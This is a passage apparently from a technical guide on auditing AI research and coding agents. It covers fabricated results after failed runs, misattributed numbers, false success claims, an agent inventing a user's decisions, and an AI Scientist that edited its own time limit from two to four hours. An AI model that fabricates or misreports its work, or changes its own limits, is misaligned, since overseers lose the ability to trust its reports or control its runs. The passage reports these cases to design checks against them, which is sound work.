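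Omissions can make a result worthless even if every number in the report is correct. Suppose the agent runs the second arm of the spelling experiment five times, with 200 new questions each time, and reports only the best score. Luck alone will make that score about four percentage points too high on average, which is more than the improvement the agent reported. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case from *InnovationEval*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that the task did not allow.

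A false statement may also be an honest error. When the agent in the spelling experiment wrote that correction "raised" accuracy, it was wrong, but nothing in its log contradicted the claim. An agent that reads a failing test and then reports a pass, however, has the evidence against its claim in its own conversation. The record can show whether the agent had already seen such evidence, though not what it intended. Comparing the report with the record will catch the false pass, but finding the honest error takes a closer look at the code or a better experiment.

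### Results invented after a failed run

Research agents in 2025 sometimes made up whole experiments. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out machine learning experiments for ten tasks, and found fabricated or invalid results in eight of them (80%). With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the researchers picked the ten by hand from a set of 201 rather than at random. The model is also several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

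When the agent hit a runtime error or a missing dependency that it could not fix, it wrote code that generated synthetic results and carried on as if the experiment had worked, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate anything. Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the paper alone. One pointed out that random sampling should have scored about 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. A judging model that could also read the code and logs found more cases.

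When a script writes made-up numbers to a results file, a run did produce them in a narrow sense. An auditor who traces a number back to that file will find it there, properly labelled, so the auditor also has to check that the script measured something.

Chen and colleagues also compared their research system with a later version of The AI Scientist. For both systems, faked results appeared in more than half of the ten tasks, and so did descriptions of methods that the code did not contain. People confirmed these findings, but they reviewed only faults that a judging model had already flagged, so they could rule out false alarms but not find faults the model had missed.

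### An integrity audit of 135 papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of newer agents in *Into the Unknown*. They asked scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to the scientists' own papers. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these follow-ups, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work. The instructions included the rules of conduct, including that the numbers in an agent's paper must trace to the logs. GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission against a list of integrity questions.

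Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. The other 114 could fail for several reasons at once:

| Reason | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper did not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent never did | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

The audit's strict pass mark explains only a minority of the failures. A submission had to pass every question, and there were about 18 per submission, so an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would pass the whole audit only 40% of the time. But if passing 90% of the questions had been enough, the number of acceptable submissions would have risen only from 21 to 31.

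GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of its 15 audits, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4. The other six agents passed none. Astra reported work it had not done in one of its papers, while Claude Fable 5 did so in nine. Astra judged its own papers, so its score needs confirmation from another judge.

Many of the faults are small and specific. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who went through all the published verdicts, mention a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs contained 320, and another that reported ten random seeds when the agent's records showed nine. These may well be careless descriptions of real work. The verdicts support that reading, since the judge failed 52% of the items on whether paper and code matched but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. It also failed just 5% of the items on selective reporting, but that rate may be too low, because a judge can find an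 omission only by searching a large record for something the paper doesn't mention.

Lee and colleagues also read the full records of 64 submissions to see how the agents had checked their work. In 58, an agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included only one setting for these families. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but copied the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported "41/41" complete, although four planned runs were missing. The agent continued to rely on this count in later reviews.

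In that case the agent did check, and it reported the result accurately. The error was in what the number 41 represented. A count of completed runs is good evidence only if the expected total comes from the plan.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed audit doesn't by itself show whether an agent invented its numbers or mixed them up. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from the agents' papers and searched the agents' files for the source of each. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors and not results. The remaining 211 divided as follows:

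| What the annotators found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The right result supports the number | 158 |
| The number is in the files, but only as something else | 47 |
| No source in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed somewhere in the agent's files. The sample was not fully random, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was really a standard deviation from a different run. Another listed the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. Some papers reported a single seed's result as the average over several. The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have quoted them from earlier literature or calculated them while writing without saving them.

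Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is misattribution rather than fabrication, because they found 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers somewhere in the agents' files. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one will usually match something. The researchers measured this by altering the last digits of reported numbers, which made them certainly wrong, and they still found 87% of the altered numbers in the files. At that rate, they would have found about 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers even if the agents had made up every one.

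The individual cases are more persuasive than the count. A baseline's score reported under the proposed method's name is very likely a mix-up, since both are the same kind of measurement. But one paper reported an overhead factor of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording a step that took 1.57 seconds, which looks more like a coincidence. Misattribution clearly happens, and probably often, but the four in five may include some invented numbers.

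### How the claim checker works

Searching for a number is therefore nearly useless as a check. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the two samples and 95% in the other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, which uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. It extracts each decimal, percentage or number in scientific notation from the paper, together with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column header and caption.
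2. It collects every number from the files that programs wrote during the runs, along with its label and file name. It ignores the paper itself, the agent's notes and the code, since a number in an agent's prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number and scores how well the words match.
4. It repeats the scoring for ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number.

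If $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper and $E$ the set of words attached to the entry in the files, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose the spelling report contains the sentence "With the spelling corrector, accuracy was 0.64." Without filler words, $C$ is {spelling, corrector, accuracy}. The log line "accuracy with corrector: 0.64", in the file `results.log`, gives $E$ = {accuracy, corrector, results, log}. The two sets share two of their five distinct words, so the score is 2/(√5 × √3), or about 0.52. A line in the same file recording a loading time of 0.64 seconds would share no words with the sentence and score 0.

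The decoys protect against certifying a wrong number that matches the words as well as the right one, which could happen in a file with hundreds of similar scores under similar labels. The checker creates them by shifting the reported number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last digit, so the decoys for 0.64 range from 0.54 to 0.74. It certifies the reported number only if it scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than all ten decoys. The spelling log contains none of the decoy values, so the checker would certify 0.64.

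That certificate would be correct even though the program never used the corrector, because the number does come from the second arm and the program itself wrote the misleading label. The checker can trace a number to a result but can't establish whether the experiment behind that result was sound.

In one case involving real papers, an agent reported 0.1000 as the result for one of its models. The number appeared 24 times in the files, so a simple search would have accepted it. The checker also compared wording. The best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11, so the checker refused to certify the result.

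Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with the simple search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same excerpts as the human annotators. These are the results on all 211 numbers, with the likelihood ratio of an acceptance added:

| | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 | 1.1 |
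| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 | 2.6 |
| Claim checker | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 | 3.7 |

The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were supported. The language model accepted nearly twice as many supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 unsupported ones, almost three times as many as the checker. All 19 were real values from the wrong place.

The researchers deliberately included many numbers that the checker had certified, so the table overstates both the share of results it certifies and how often it accepts unsupported numbers. In an ordinary sample, it would certify only about 23% of the results in a paper. Corrected figures from a second, held-out sample imply that it accepts roughly 4% of unsupported numbers, although that estimate is based on only two wrong certificates.

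Of the 126 numbers that the checker did not certify, 80 were supported, so a lack of certification does not show that a number is wrong. Some of the 80 appeared in sentences that reported several results, which weakened the match, and others came from grids of similar results where the decoys matched equally well. It is sensible to let the checker certify what it can and send the rest to a person, with a language model to help sort them. In the data reserved for testing, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the checker and Claude accepted were supported.

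The decoy test didn't improve the checker's accuracy on the labelled numbers, and it made the checker withhold some correct certificates. But it helps catch invented numbers. With the test, the checker certified 1.3% of numbers altered to be wrong; without it, the checker would have certified 19%. Someone worried only about mix-ups could leave the test out, but keeping it seems wise because the data can't rule out invented numbers.

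### Changing the judge

When the researchers ran the checker on 99 of the papers, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. It certified 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, although the official judge had rated that agent's integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge had only two or three questions per paper about whether numbers were traceable, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it checked a few headline figures and missed the rest. Another possible reason is that the papers pack more numbers into each sentence, which makes certification harder.

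Claude Opus 5.5 also judged 30 of the submissions again, with the same questions and grading code. It passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6. Like the official judge, it rated the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, which makes it less likely that Astra's good result came only from judging itself. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be due to chance.

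Part of the disagreement may be noise. Lee and colleagues had each judge grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 69%. In the comparison on 30 submissions, Claude graded most only once. But noise can't easily explain all of the disagreement, because Claude also failed significantly fewer individual questions. The 21 passes out of 135 therefore reflect one judge's grading, and a different judge might have passed many more.

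No one has established which judge is right, either. Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists who had set the problems, and it agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. But the scientists' review did not include comparing the papers with the logs.

### Agents' verdicts against a traced result

A report is easier to check when there is a fixed number to look for. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to reproduce one preset result from each of 100 machine learning papers. At the end of each run, the agent stated whether it had succeeded. An auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5, treated that statement as unverified. It traced the reported number to the execution that had produced it and, where the logs were not enough, wrote its own scripts to recalculate the score from the saved outputs.

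| | Reproductions claimed | Reproductions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| The other two agents | 66 | 36 |
| Total | 128 | 73 |

At least 63 of the 128 claims (49%) were false, more than the 55 that the totals suggest. An agent's correct claims can't outnumber its claims or its confirmed results, so at most 10 of MiniMax's claims, 19 of DeepSeek's and 36 of the other agents' were correct.

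DeepSeek succeeded more often than it claimed. Some of its runs may have ended without a readable verdict, as 41 of the 400 runs did overall, but an agent's claims are also more credible when it is slow to claim success. A user who saw only the number of claimed successes would have ranked MiniMax well above DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek was the best of the four agents and MiniMax the worst. The comparison is limited because the auditor makes mistakes, although its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders, and because none of the four agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

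In nine of the runs, the agent reported a number from the original authors' files instead of measuring it. A search would find such a number under the right label, so a checker has to trace it to code the agent ran, not just to a matching file.

### False reports in everyday coding

Coding agents mostly report their work in short messages to a developer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers 20,574 real sessions. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of these, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report of the agent's own work. Typically, the agent said that a feature, an upload or a deployment worked, and the developer replied that it did not. In nearly half of these cases the conversation did not reveal the cause, so we can't tell how many were honest errors.

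The figure is a share of complaints, so it leaves out false reports that developers never noticed and those they fixed without complaining. The share has grown over time, but complaints per message have fallen overall, so the growth doesn't show that false reports have become more frequent. They may have declined more slowly than other problems.

Another group of researchers had a language model read whole sessions from SWE-chat, one of the two collections behind that study, whether or not the developer complained. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. A case counted as severe only if it was blatant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one session, an agent asked the user 16 questions through a broken tool, got 16 blank replies, and then wrote a list of decisions the user had supposedly made.

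The two studies' percentages differ in what they count (complaints or sessions), in how a case comes to light, and in how severe it has to be, so the twelvefold difference between them does not mean that one study found twelve times as many false reports as the other. At the rates in the larger study, 1,000 sessions contain about 783 complaints, of which 177 concern false reports. If 18 of those sessions also contained a severe case, both percentages would be correct for the same sessions.

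The audits of research papers can't be compared with either figure, because a long paper has many more chances to fail. The 99 papers that the claim checker processed averaged 147 numbers each. If each number had just a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 77% of the papers would contain at least one error.

None of these figures gives the chance that a particular message of "done" is false, which Zeng and colleagues measured only for benchmark tasks.

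### Keeping a record that others can check

A team can make most of these faults much easier to find by deciding in advance what each run must leave behind. For the run with the timeouts, the record might be:

```
run: 07
code version: 3f9a
arm: with corrector
questions planned: 200
questions scored: 170
questions timed out: 30
accuracy: 0.64
exit code: 0
```

The harness should write the run number, code version and exit code. It should also take the planned total from the plan, so that a mistake in the launch script can't lower the total as it did in the "41/41" case. Every number in the report then carries a run number. A score that no run produced has no run number to cite, and a reader can easily see if a result for 200 questions cites a pilot run with 50.

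Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend descriptive labels and reports that take their values directly from the result files, which they expect would remove most of the misattribution they saw. Taking values from the files would prevent copying errors, but it would not stop an agent from inserting the baseline's score where the new method's should be. Agents in this benchmark already inserted computed values automatically in many cases. Someone still has to compare each value's label with the sentence that reports it, as the claim checker does.

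To expose omissions, the harness can attach a complete list of runs to the report, including those that crashed and those the agent decided not to use. A reader who sees five runs of the same arm but only one reported score can then ask whether the other four were left out. Claims about checks can follow the same rule as numbers, so a sentence about three random seeds has to cite three runs.

This check works only if the agent cannot change the record. If the agent can edit the log or add its own entries, a false record can match a false report. The harness should therefore keep its copy where the agent has no write permission.

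## Setting limits on time, cost and debug iterations

The harness should also record whether each run ended because the model approved it or because it hit a hard limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends capping the number of turns in any loop that could otherwise retry indefinitely. Most people set such limits to control costs, but a limit also changes how many of the approved runs are wrong.

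### Finding the limit that matters

CodeScientist enforced three limits on each of its 250 runs as a whole:

| | Limit | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| Debug iterations | 25 | 15.8 |
| Cost | $10 | $4.23 |
| Time | 6 hours | 131 minutes |

Within a single iteration, the program could spend at most $1 on model calls and run for at most 90 minutes. Jansen and colleagues report how the runs ended:

| Ending | Share of runs |
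|---|---|
| Reflection step declared the experiment complete | 41% |
| Iteration limit | 32% |
| Time limit | 18% |
| Program too long for the model to write out | 9% |
| Cost limit | 0% |

The average run used 63% of its iterations, 42% of its money and 36% of its time, but the time limit stopped 45 runs and the cost limit stopped none. Average use is a poor guide to which limit matters because a few very slow runs can reach the time limit while most finish quickly. If those 45 runs each took the full six hours, they used about half of all the running time, and the other 205 averaged about 80 minutes.

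The reasons for stopping are therefore a better guide than the averages. It also helps to work out which limit a run would reach first. A run limited to 25 iterations, six hours and $10 will run out of time before iterations if each iteration takes more than 14.4 minutes on average, and out of money before iterations if each costs more than 40 cents on average. CodeScientist's iterations averaged about 8 minutes and 27 cents, so a typical run that was never approved would reach the iteration limit first. Spending was probably low partly because Jansen and colleagues told the system to prefer GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, for the experiments themselves.

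So doubling the cost limit would have rescued no runs. Raising the iteration limit would have let 80 runs continue, but it is unclear how many would have succeeded, since Jansen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to bugs that the system never managed to fix. The 9% of runs with overlong programs needed a different model, because each reflection reply had to contain the whole program and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write only about 8,000 tokens at a time, far fewer than newer models can.

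The limits on a single iteration don't appear among the endings, because they stop a program and not the whole run.

### Open and hidden failures

When a limit ends a run, the failure is visible because the harness has no approval from the model. A person can then rerun the task, raise the limit or give up. A wrong approval is hidden because its record looks just like that of a correct one. The 59% of CodeScientist's runs that the model never approved wasted time and money, but they never reached the reporting step, so all the false discoveries came from approved runs.

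In the finite element study, Hamdi and colleagues gave each agent 2 million tokens, 200 iterations and two hours. These limits stopped 9 of 510 runs in SimpleAgent and 83 of 510 in OpenHands. Of those 92 runs, 91 ran out of tokens and one ran out of time. The iteration limit was too high to stop any run, since a run that averages more than 10,000 tokens per iteration runs out of tokens before it reaches 200 iterations.

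One task was to simulate how bonded surfaces pull apart. Kimi K3 solved a version of it in all five single-pass attempts, but used up its tokens in all five OpenHands attempts and submitted nothing. In a table of success rates, this looks the same as GPT-5.6 Luna's five wrong submissions on the three-dimensional task described earlier, even though Kimi needed more tokens or a less wasteful harness and Luna needed a better check.

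Splitting the failures this way also changes how the two harnesses compare. OpenHands produced 33 fewer correct programs than SimpleAgent but also 43 fewer hidden failures. Ignoring running costs, OpenHands is the better choice if a hidden failure does more than about three quarters as much harm as a correct program does good. We can't attribute this entirely to the limits, because the harnesses differ in many other ways.

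A harness can also hide failures that would otherwise be visible. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, automatically submits whatever edits exist when a run exceeds its budget. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a critic model that advises a coding agent during its work. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic gets extra instructions to recommend submission if the changes address the issue or if the agent seems stuck in a loop, along with a warning that unsubmitted work will be lost. This is sensible on a benchmark, where hidden tests grade every submission and a missing one scores zero. Without hidden tests, the same rule would present a stuck agent's work as finished.

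The harness should keep the work from a stopped run but label it as unapproved, because some of that work will be correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's code after every step of a benchmark task and later ran the hidden tests on each version. When the open model Qwen3-Coder solved a task from SWE-bench Verified, its code was typically correct by step 30, but the model continued to about step 48. GPT-6 Luna typically had correct code by step 9 and took about six more steps. A limit between those points would have stopped an agent that had already solved the task.

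Earlier versions are also worth saving. In 1% to 8% of runs that reached correct code, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong version.

### How the iteration limit affects wrong approvals

A simple model of the loop shows why a high limit can be harmful. Suppose that each attempt produces correct code with probability $p$. The reflection step approves correct code with probability $s$ and wrong code with probability $f$, and every rejection leads to a new attempt. (The earlier formulas used $p$, $t$ and $f$ for finished runs, while these probabilities apply to single attempts.) The chance that an attempt ends in approval, right or wrong, is

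$$a = ps + (1-p)f$$

The loop reaches attempt $k$ only if the model has rejected the first $k-1$ attempts, which happens with probability $(1-a)^{k-1}$. The chance that a given attempt is wrong and wins approval is $(1-p)f$. Adding up over a limit of $K$ attempts gives the chance that the run ends in a wrong approval:

$$W_K = (1-p)f\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-a)^{k-1} = (1-p)f\,\frac{1-(1-a)^K}{a}$$

The chance of a right approval is the same expression with $ps$ in place of $(1-p)f$.

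Now suppose there are 100 tasks, half of them easy, with $p = 0.5$, and half very hard, with $p = 0.02$. Let $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.15$, which makes an approval more informative than most of those described so far.

| Iteration limit | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Stopped by the limit | Error share among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 11 | 64 | 31% |
| 5 | 46 | 33 | 21 | 42% |
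| 25 | 49 | 51 | under 1 | 51% |

With a limit of 25, almost every run ends in approval, but more than half of the approvals are wrong.

Raising the limit increases the overall share of approvals that are wrong, even though the check gets no worse. Most easy tasks leave the loop within the first few attempts, while the hard ones remain, and each new attempt is another chance for a wrong program to be approved. For tasks of equal difficulty, the share doesn't depend on the limit, because the factor containing $K$ cancels when you divide wrong approvals by all approvals. It is 14% for the easy tasks and 89% for the hard ones.

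The second attempt adds about 11 right approvals and 8 wrong ones. From the third on, each attempt adds more wrong approvals than right ones. If a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is two attempts. Going from 5 attempts to 25 adds 3 right approvals and 18 wrong ones, which would leave almost anyone worse off.

A better check lowers the error share, but the share still rises with more attempts. With $f = 0.05$, it is 13% at one attempt and 35% at 25. Restarting a stopped run effectively raises the limit, since five rounds of five attempts are the same as 25 attempts in this model.

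All of this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being correct and that no verdict depends on earlier ones. Real loops break these assumptions. An agent usually revises its last program, and feedback from the run can make the next version more likely to be right. A model that has rejected a fault once may well reject it again, so wrong approvals would accumulate more slowly. But crashes and other visible errors are the easiest to find and fix, so the wrong programs that remain late in a run may be the ones most likely to be approved.

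The example does not model CodeScientist, where almost a third of the runs went through 25 iterations without approval. Many of those programs probably kept crashing or printing obvious errors, so even a weak reflection step could reject them. The relevant value of $f$ is the one for programs that run and look plausible.

One consequence of the formula does fit real data. Among tasks of equal difficulty, right and wrong approvals should take equally long. Zeng and colleagues compared sessions in which the same model worked on the same engineering step. Sessions that passed lasted about as long as those that failed, with a median ratio of 1.05. The match is loose because some failed sessions ended without an approval.

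To choose a limit for a particular system, a team could record the iteration at which each run was approved, then audit a sample of early and late approvals. If the late approvals are much worse, the team can lower the limit or have a person review late approvals.

### What happened when researchers changed the budget

Many current agents stop long before they reach a time limit. Zeng and colleagues allowed two to four hours per step, but only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of its allowed time. In 26% of failed steps, the agent named specific failing checks or missing features in its final report and stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. Only 3% cited the time limit as a reason for stopping.

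A longer time limit would probably have made little difference to most of these agents. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro were exceptions, running out of time in 39% and 24% of their failed steps. Zeng and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their data whether more time would help, because failing agents rarely use up the time they have.

A very tight limit reduces the number of successes. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on repairing short Python functions. In the main experiment, the model attempted each of 136 repairs four times under each condition. A token limit worth about two attempts lowered the share of successful runs from 73.5% to 53.5%. It also cut the tokens used per success from 13,720 to 1,179, because the runs without this limit used many tokens on functions that the model never fixed.

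In this experiment, the loop ended when the code passed the hidden tests, so the model did not judge its own code and $f$ was close to zero. The limit could only turn successes into open failures. If the model approved its own work, the same limit would also prevent some wrong approvals, so the 20-point loss overstates the case against tight limits.

On a second set of 18 programs, limits sized for about one, two and four attempts gave success rates of 63%, 71% and 82%. If every attempt had an independent 63% chance, two attempts would succeed 86% of the time and four 98%. The actual rates were lower partly because some programs are harder to fix than others. Later attempts also use more tokens than the first, so the larger limits allowed fewer than two and four attempts.

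More attempts help only a model that has some chance of solving the task. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) varied how many times agents could run their code while solving problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, two deliberately awkward languages. Claude Opus 4.6 improved substantially with more runs and solved 64 problems in each language when there was no limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero at every limit and solved only 4 problems in each language without one. For a model like Haiku on these tasks, $p$ is close to zero. If it could approve its own work, nearly all the approvals added by extra attempts would be wrong.

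The experiment that bears most directly on faithfulness is in *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents different amounts of time to write mocks for existing tests. Mocks are stand-ins for parts of a program that a test can't easily use for real, such as a payment service. With more time, somewhat more of the tests ran and passed, but the mocks' behaviour was no more faithful to the reference versions that developers had checked. This is what one would expect if agents spend the extra time fixing the errors they can see.

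None of these experiments measured how the share of accepted runs that are wrong changes with the limit. To find out, someone would have to run the same self-approving agent with several iteration limits and grade every approval with hidden tests.

### Telling the agent how much is left

Telling the agent its limit may help it plan. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), an agent studies crystal structures, and the harness includes the time remaining in each prompt to continue so that the agent can choose tests that fit. But each run had a 24-hour limit and none reached it, so the results can't show whether the information helped.

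Nabi and colleagues tested the idea properly, using a placebo. At the same enforced limit, some runs got a sentence stating the token budget, others got an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and the rest got neither:

| Added sentence | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| Token budget | 57.9% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 60.7% |

Success was about four points higher when agents were told their budget, but it rose at least as much with a placebo, an irrelevant sentence saying that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. The difference between the two sentences is small enough to be chance. At a tighter limit, agents that knew their budget did slightly worse than those given the placebo. A countdown on every turn made no difference either, with 58.0% success compared with 58.7% for an irrelevant line.

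These results may not carry over to long research tasks. The model in this study wrote one short program per turn, so it had little to plan. An agent with six hours left can choose between a large experiment and a small one, and knowing the time remaining seems useful for that choice. The instructions in *Steer, Don't Solve* also warn the agent that unsubmitted work will be lost. It is safer to invite the agent to list what it has not finished.

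### Cost limits and small samples

A limit can affect a run without stopping it. No CodeScientist run reached the $10 limit, but Jansen and colleagues designed the experiments to be cheap and fast, at about $4 and two hours each. They acknowledge that the small samples produced false positives, like the three discoveries that larger reruns did not reproduce, and that the experiments could probably detect only the largest effects.

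The spelling experiment shows how large the problem can be. Suppose each question costs a quarter of a cent in model calls. A $1 limit per iteration would cover 400 questions, or 200 per arm. If the corrector improves accuracy by three percentage points, an experiment of this size has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 4,100 questions per arm and cost about $20 in total, twice what CodeScientist could spend on a whole run. Using the same questions in both arms would reduce the number needed.

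Any significant results will also be exaggerated. With 200 questions per arm, a gap has to be nine or ten points to be significant, so any significant improvement would look at least three times as large as the real one.

Running many cheap experiments and picking out the interesting ones makes this worse. CodeScientist ran each idea five times, and on average about two runs ended in approval. One interesting result was enough to flag the idea. If "interesting" had meant significant at the 5% level, an idea with no real effect would have had about a 10% chance of producing at least one such result, and 50 such ideas would have yielded about five false discoveries.

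A program can follow its plan perfectly and still use too few samples, so the reflection step can't fix this by reading the code more carefully. An agent may also shrink the sample to fit the budget, so the plan should state a minimum sample size. If the budget can't cover that minimum, the harness should stop the run and openly report the failure.

It also makes sense to budget separately for debugging and measurement, setting a low limit on debug iterations and reserving most of the money for one large final run. Jansen and colleagues similarly suggest spending more on the experiments most likely to be useful.

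### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

A limit works only if the agent can't edit it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an experiment by the original AI Scientist ran past its two-hour limit, the system edited its code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. The timer and iteration counter should therefore run in a separate process that the agent can't edit or restart. CodeScientist's proxy is a good model for limits on spending.

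## Choosing between repairing, resampling and starting again

When the reflection step rejects a program and some budget is left, the loop can spend it in three ways:

- **Repair:** the model sees its program and what went wrong, and edits it.
- **Resampling:** the model gets only the original task and writes a new program, as if the old one had never existed.
- **Fresh start:** after some failed repairs, the harness clears the conversation and begins again from the task, with repairs allowed as before.

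If the reflection step finds that the spelling program searches with the original question instead of the corrected one, the model can fix the bug by changing one word, and writing a new program would be wasteful. But if it finds only that the scores look odd, the model may edit the wrong lines for ten rounds, while a new program might well use the corrector properly the first time.

Most loops, including CodeScientist's, repair by default. It is hard to test whether repair deserves to be the default, because a model's output varies from one try to the next, so any second try helps. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small model solved 56.6% of its tasks at the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight repairs with test output, but 74.9% after eight retries with no feedback. A fair comparison therefore gives each method the same total budget, whether counted in attempts, tokens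 or dollars.

### Modest gains in 2023

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of repair with resampling. It counted every first draft and repair against the budget, and compared the result with the same number of independently generated programs. It tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its numbers are now out of date.

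The gains from repair were modest and sometimes absent. On APPS, a set of interview and contest problems, GPT-4 did best with many first drafts and few repairs to each. Ten first drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. Two first drafts with ten repairs each did slightly worse than independent programs, at 0.97 times their pass rate. More drafts make it more likely that one is close enough to fix.

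Repair worked much better when a stronger model or a person explained the bug. With a stronger model's explanations, a weaker model beat both its own self-repair and resampling at every budget. Olausson and colleagues also asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations to 52.6% with the human ones. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans. GPT-4 could often write the right code when given a correct diagnosis, so a poor diagnosis in the reflection step also leads to a poor repair.

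### How fast repair wears out

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to work out when a loop should stop repairing. They model the effectiveness of debugging attempt $t$ as

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $E_0$ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every $\ln 2/\lambda$ attempts. More generally, it has fallen by $\theta$ percent after

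$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{100}{100-\theta}$$

For Qwen2.5-coder, $\lambda$ is 0.4624, so each attempt is about 63% as effective as the one before. The model loses half its effectiveness after 0.693/0.4624 = 1.5 attempts and 80% after 1.609/0.4624 = 3.5 attempts, which Adnan and Kuhn round up to 2 and 4.

They then tested fresh starts at those two points, with six attempts in total under every condition. These are the results for six of the nine models, as percentages of problems solved:

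| | No fresh start | Fresh start at 50% loss | Fresh start at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Mistral | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

All nine models did better with at least one of the two restart points, and some weaker ones gained eight to ten percentage points without using more compute. Codestral and Devstral each solved one problem fewer when they restarted at the 50% point, a difference well within random variation.

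The decay curve alone doesn't justify restarting, because the problems left for later attempts are harder under any method. Verma saw returns flatten in every condition, including resampling. The comparison in the table is better evidence, but it lacks a control in which all six attempts are independent, so it can't show whether the repairs between restarts helped.

The evidence for the index is also limited. Adnan and Kuhn fitted it only on HumanEval, with mostly small or old models. The curve fitted poorly for three of the 18 models, including a preview version of GPT-4, and they could not fit it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved everything within about two attempts. The paper gives two values of $\lambda$ for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, 0.47 and 0.33, which put the 80% point at attempts 4 and 5 respectively. The formula is best used to summarise a team's own data, not to supply ready-made limits.

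### What the failed program does to the next attempt

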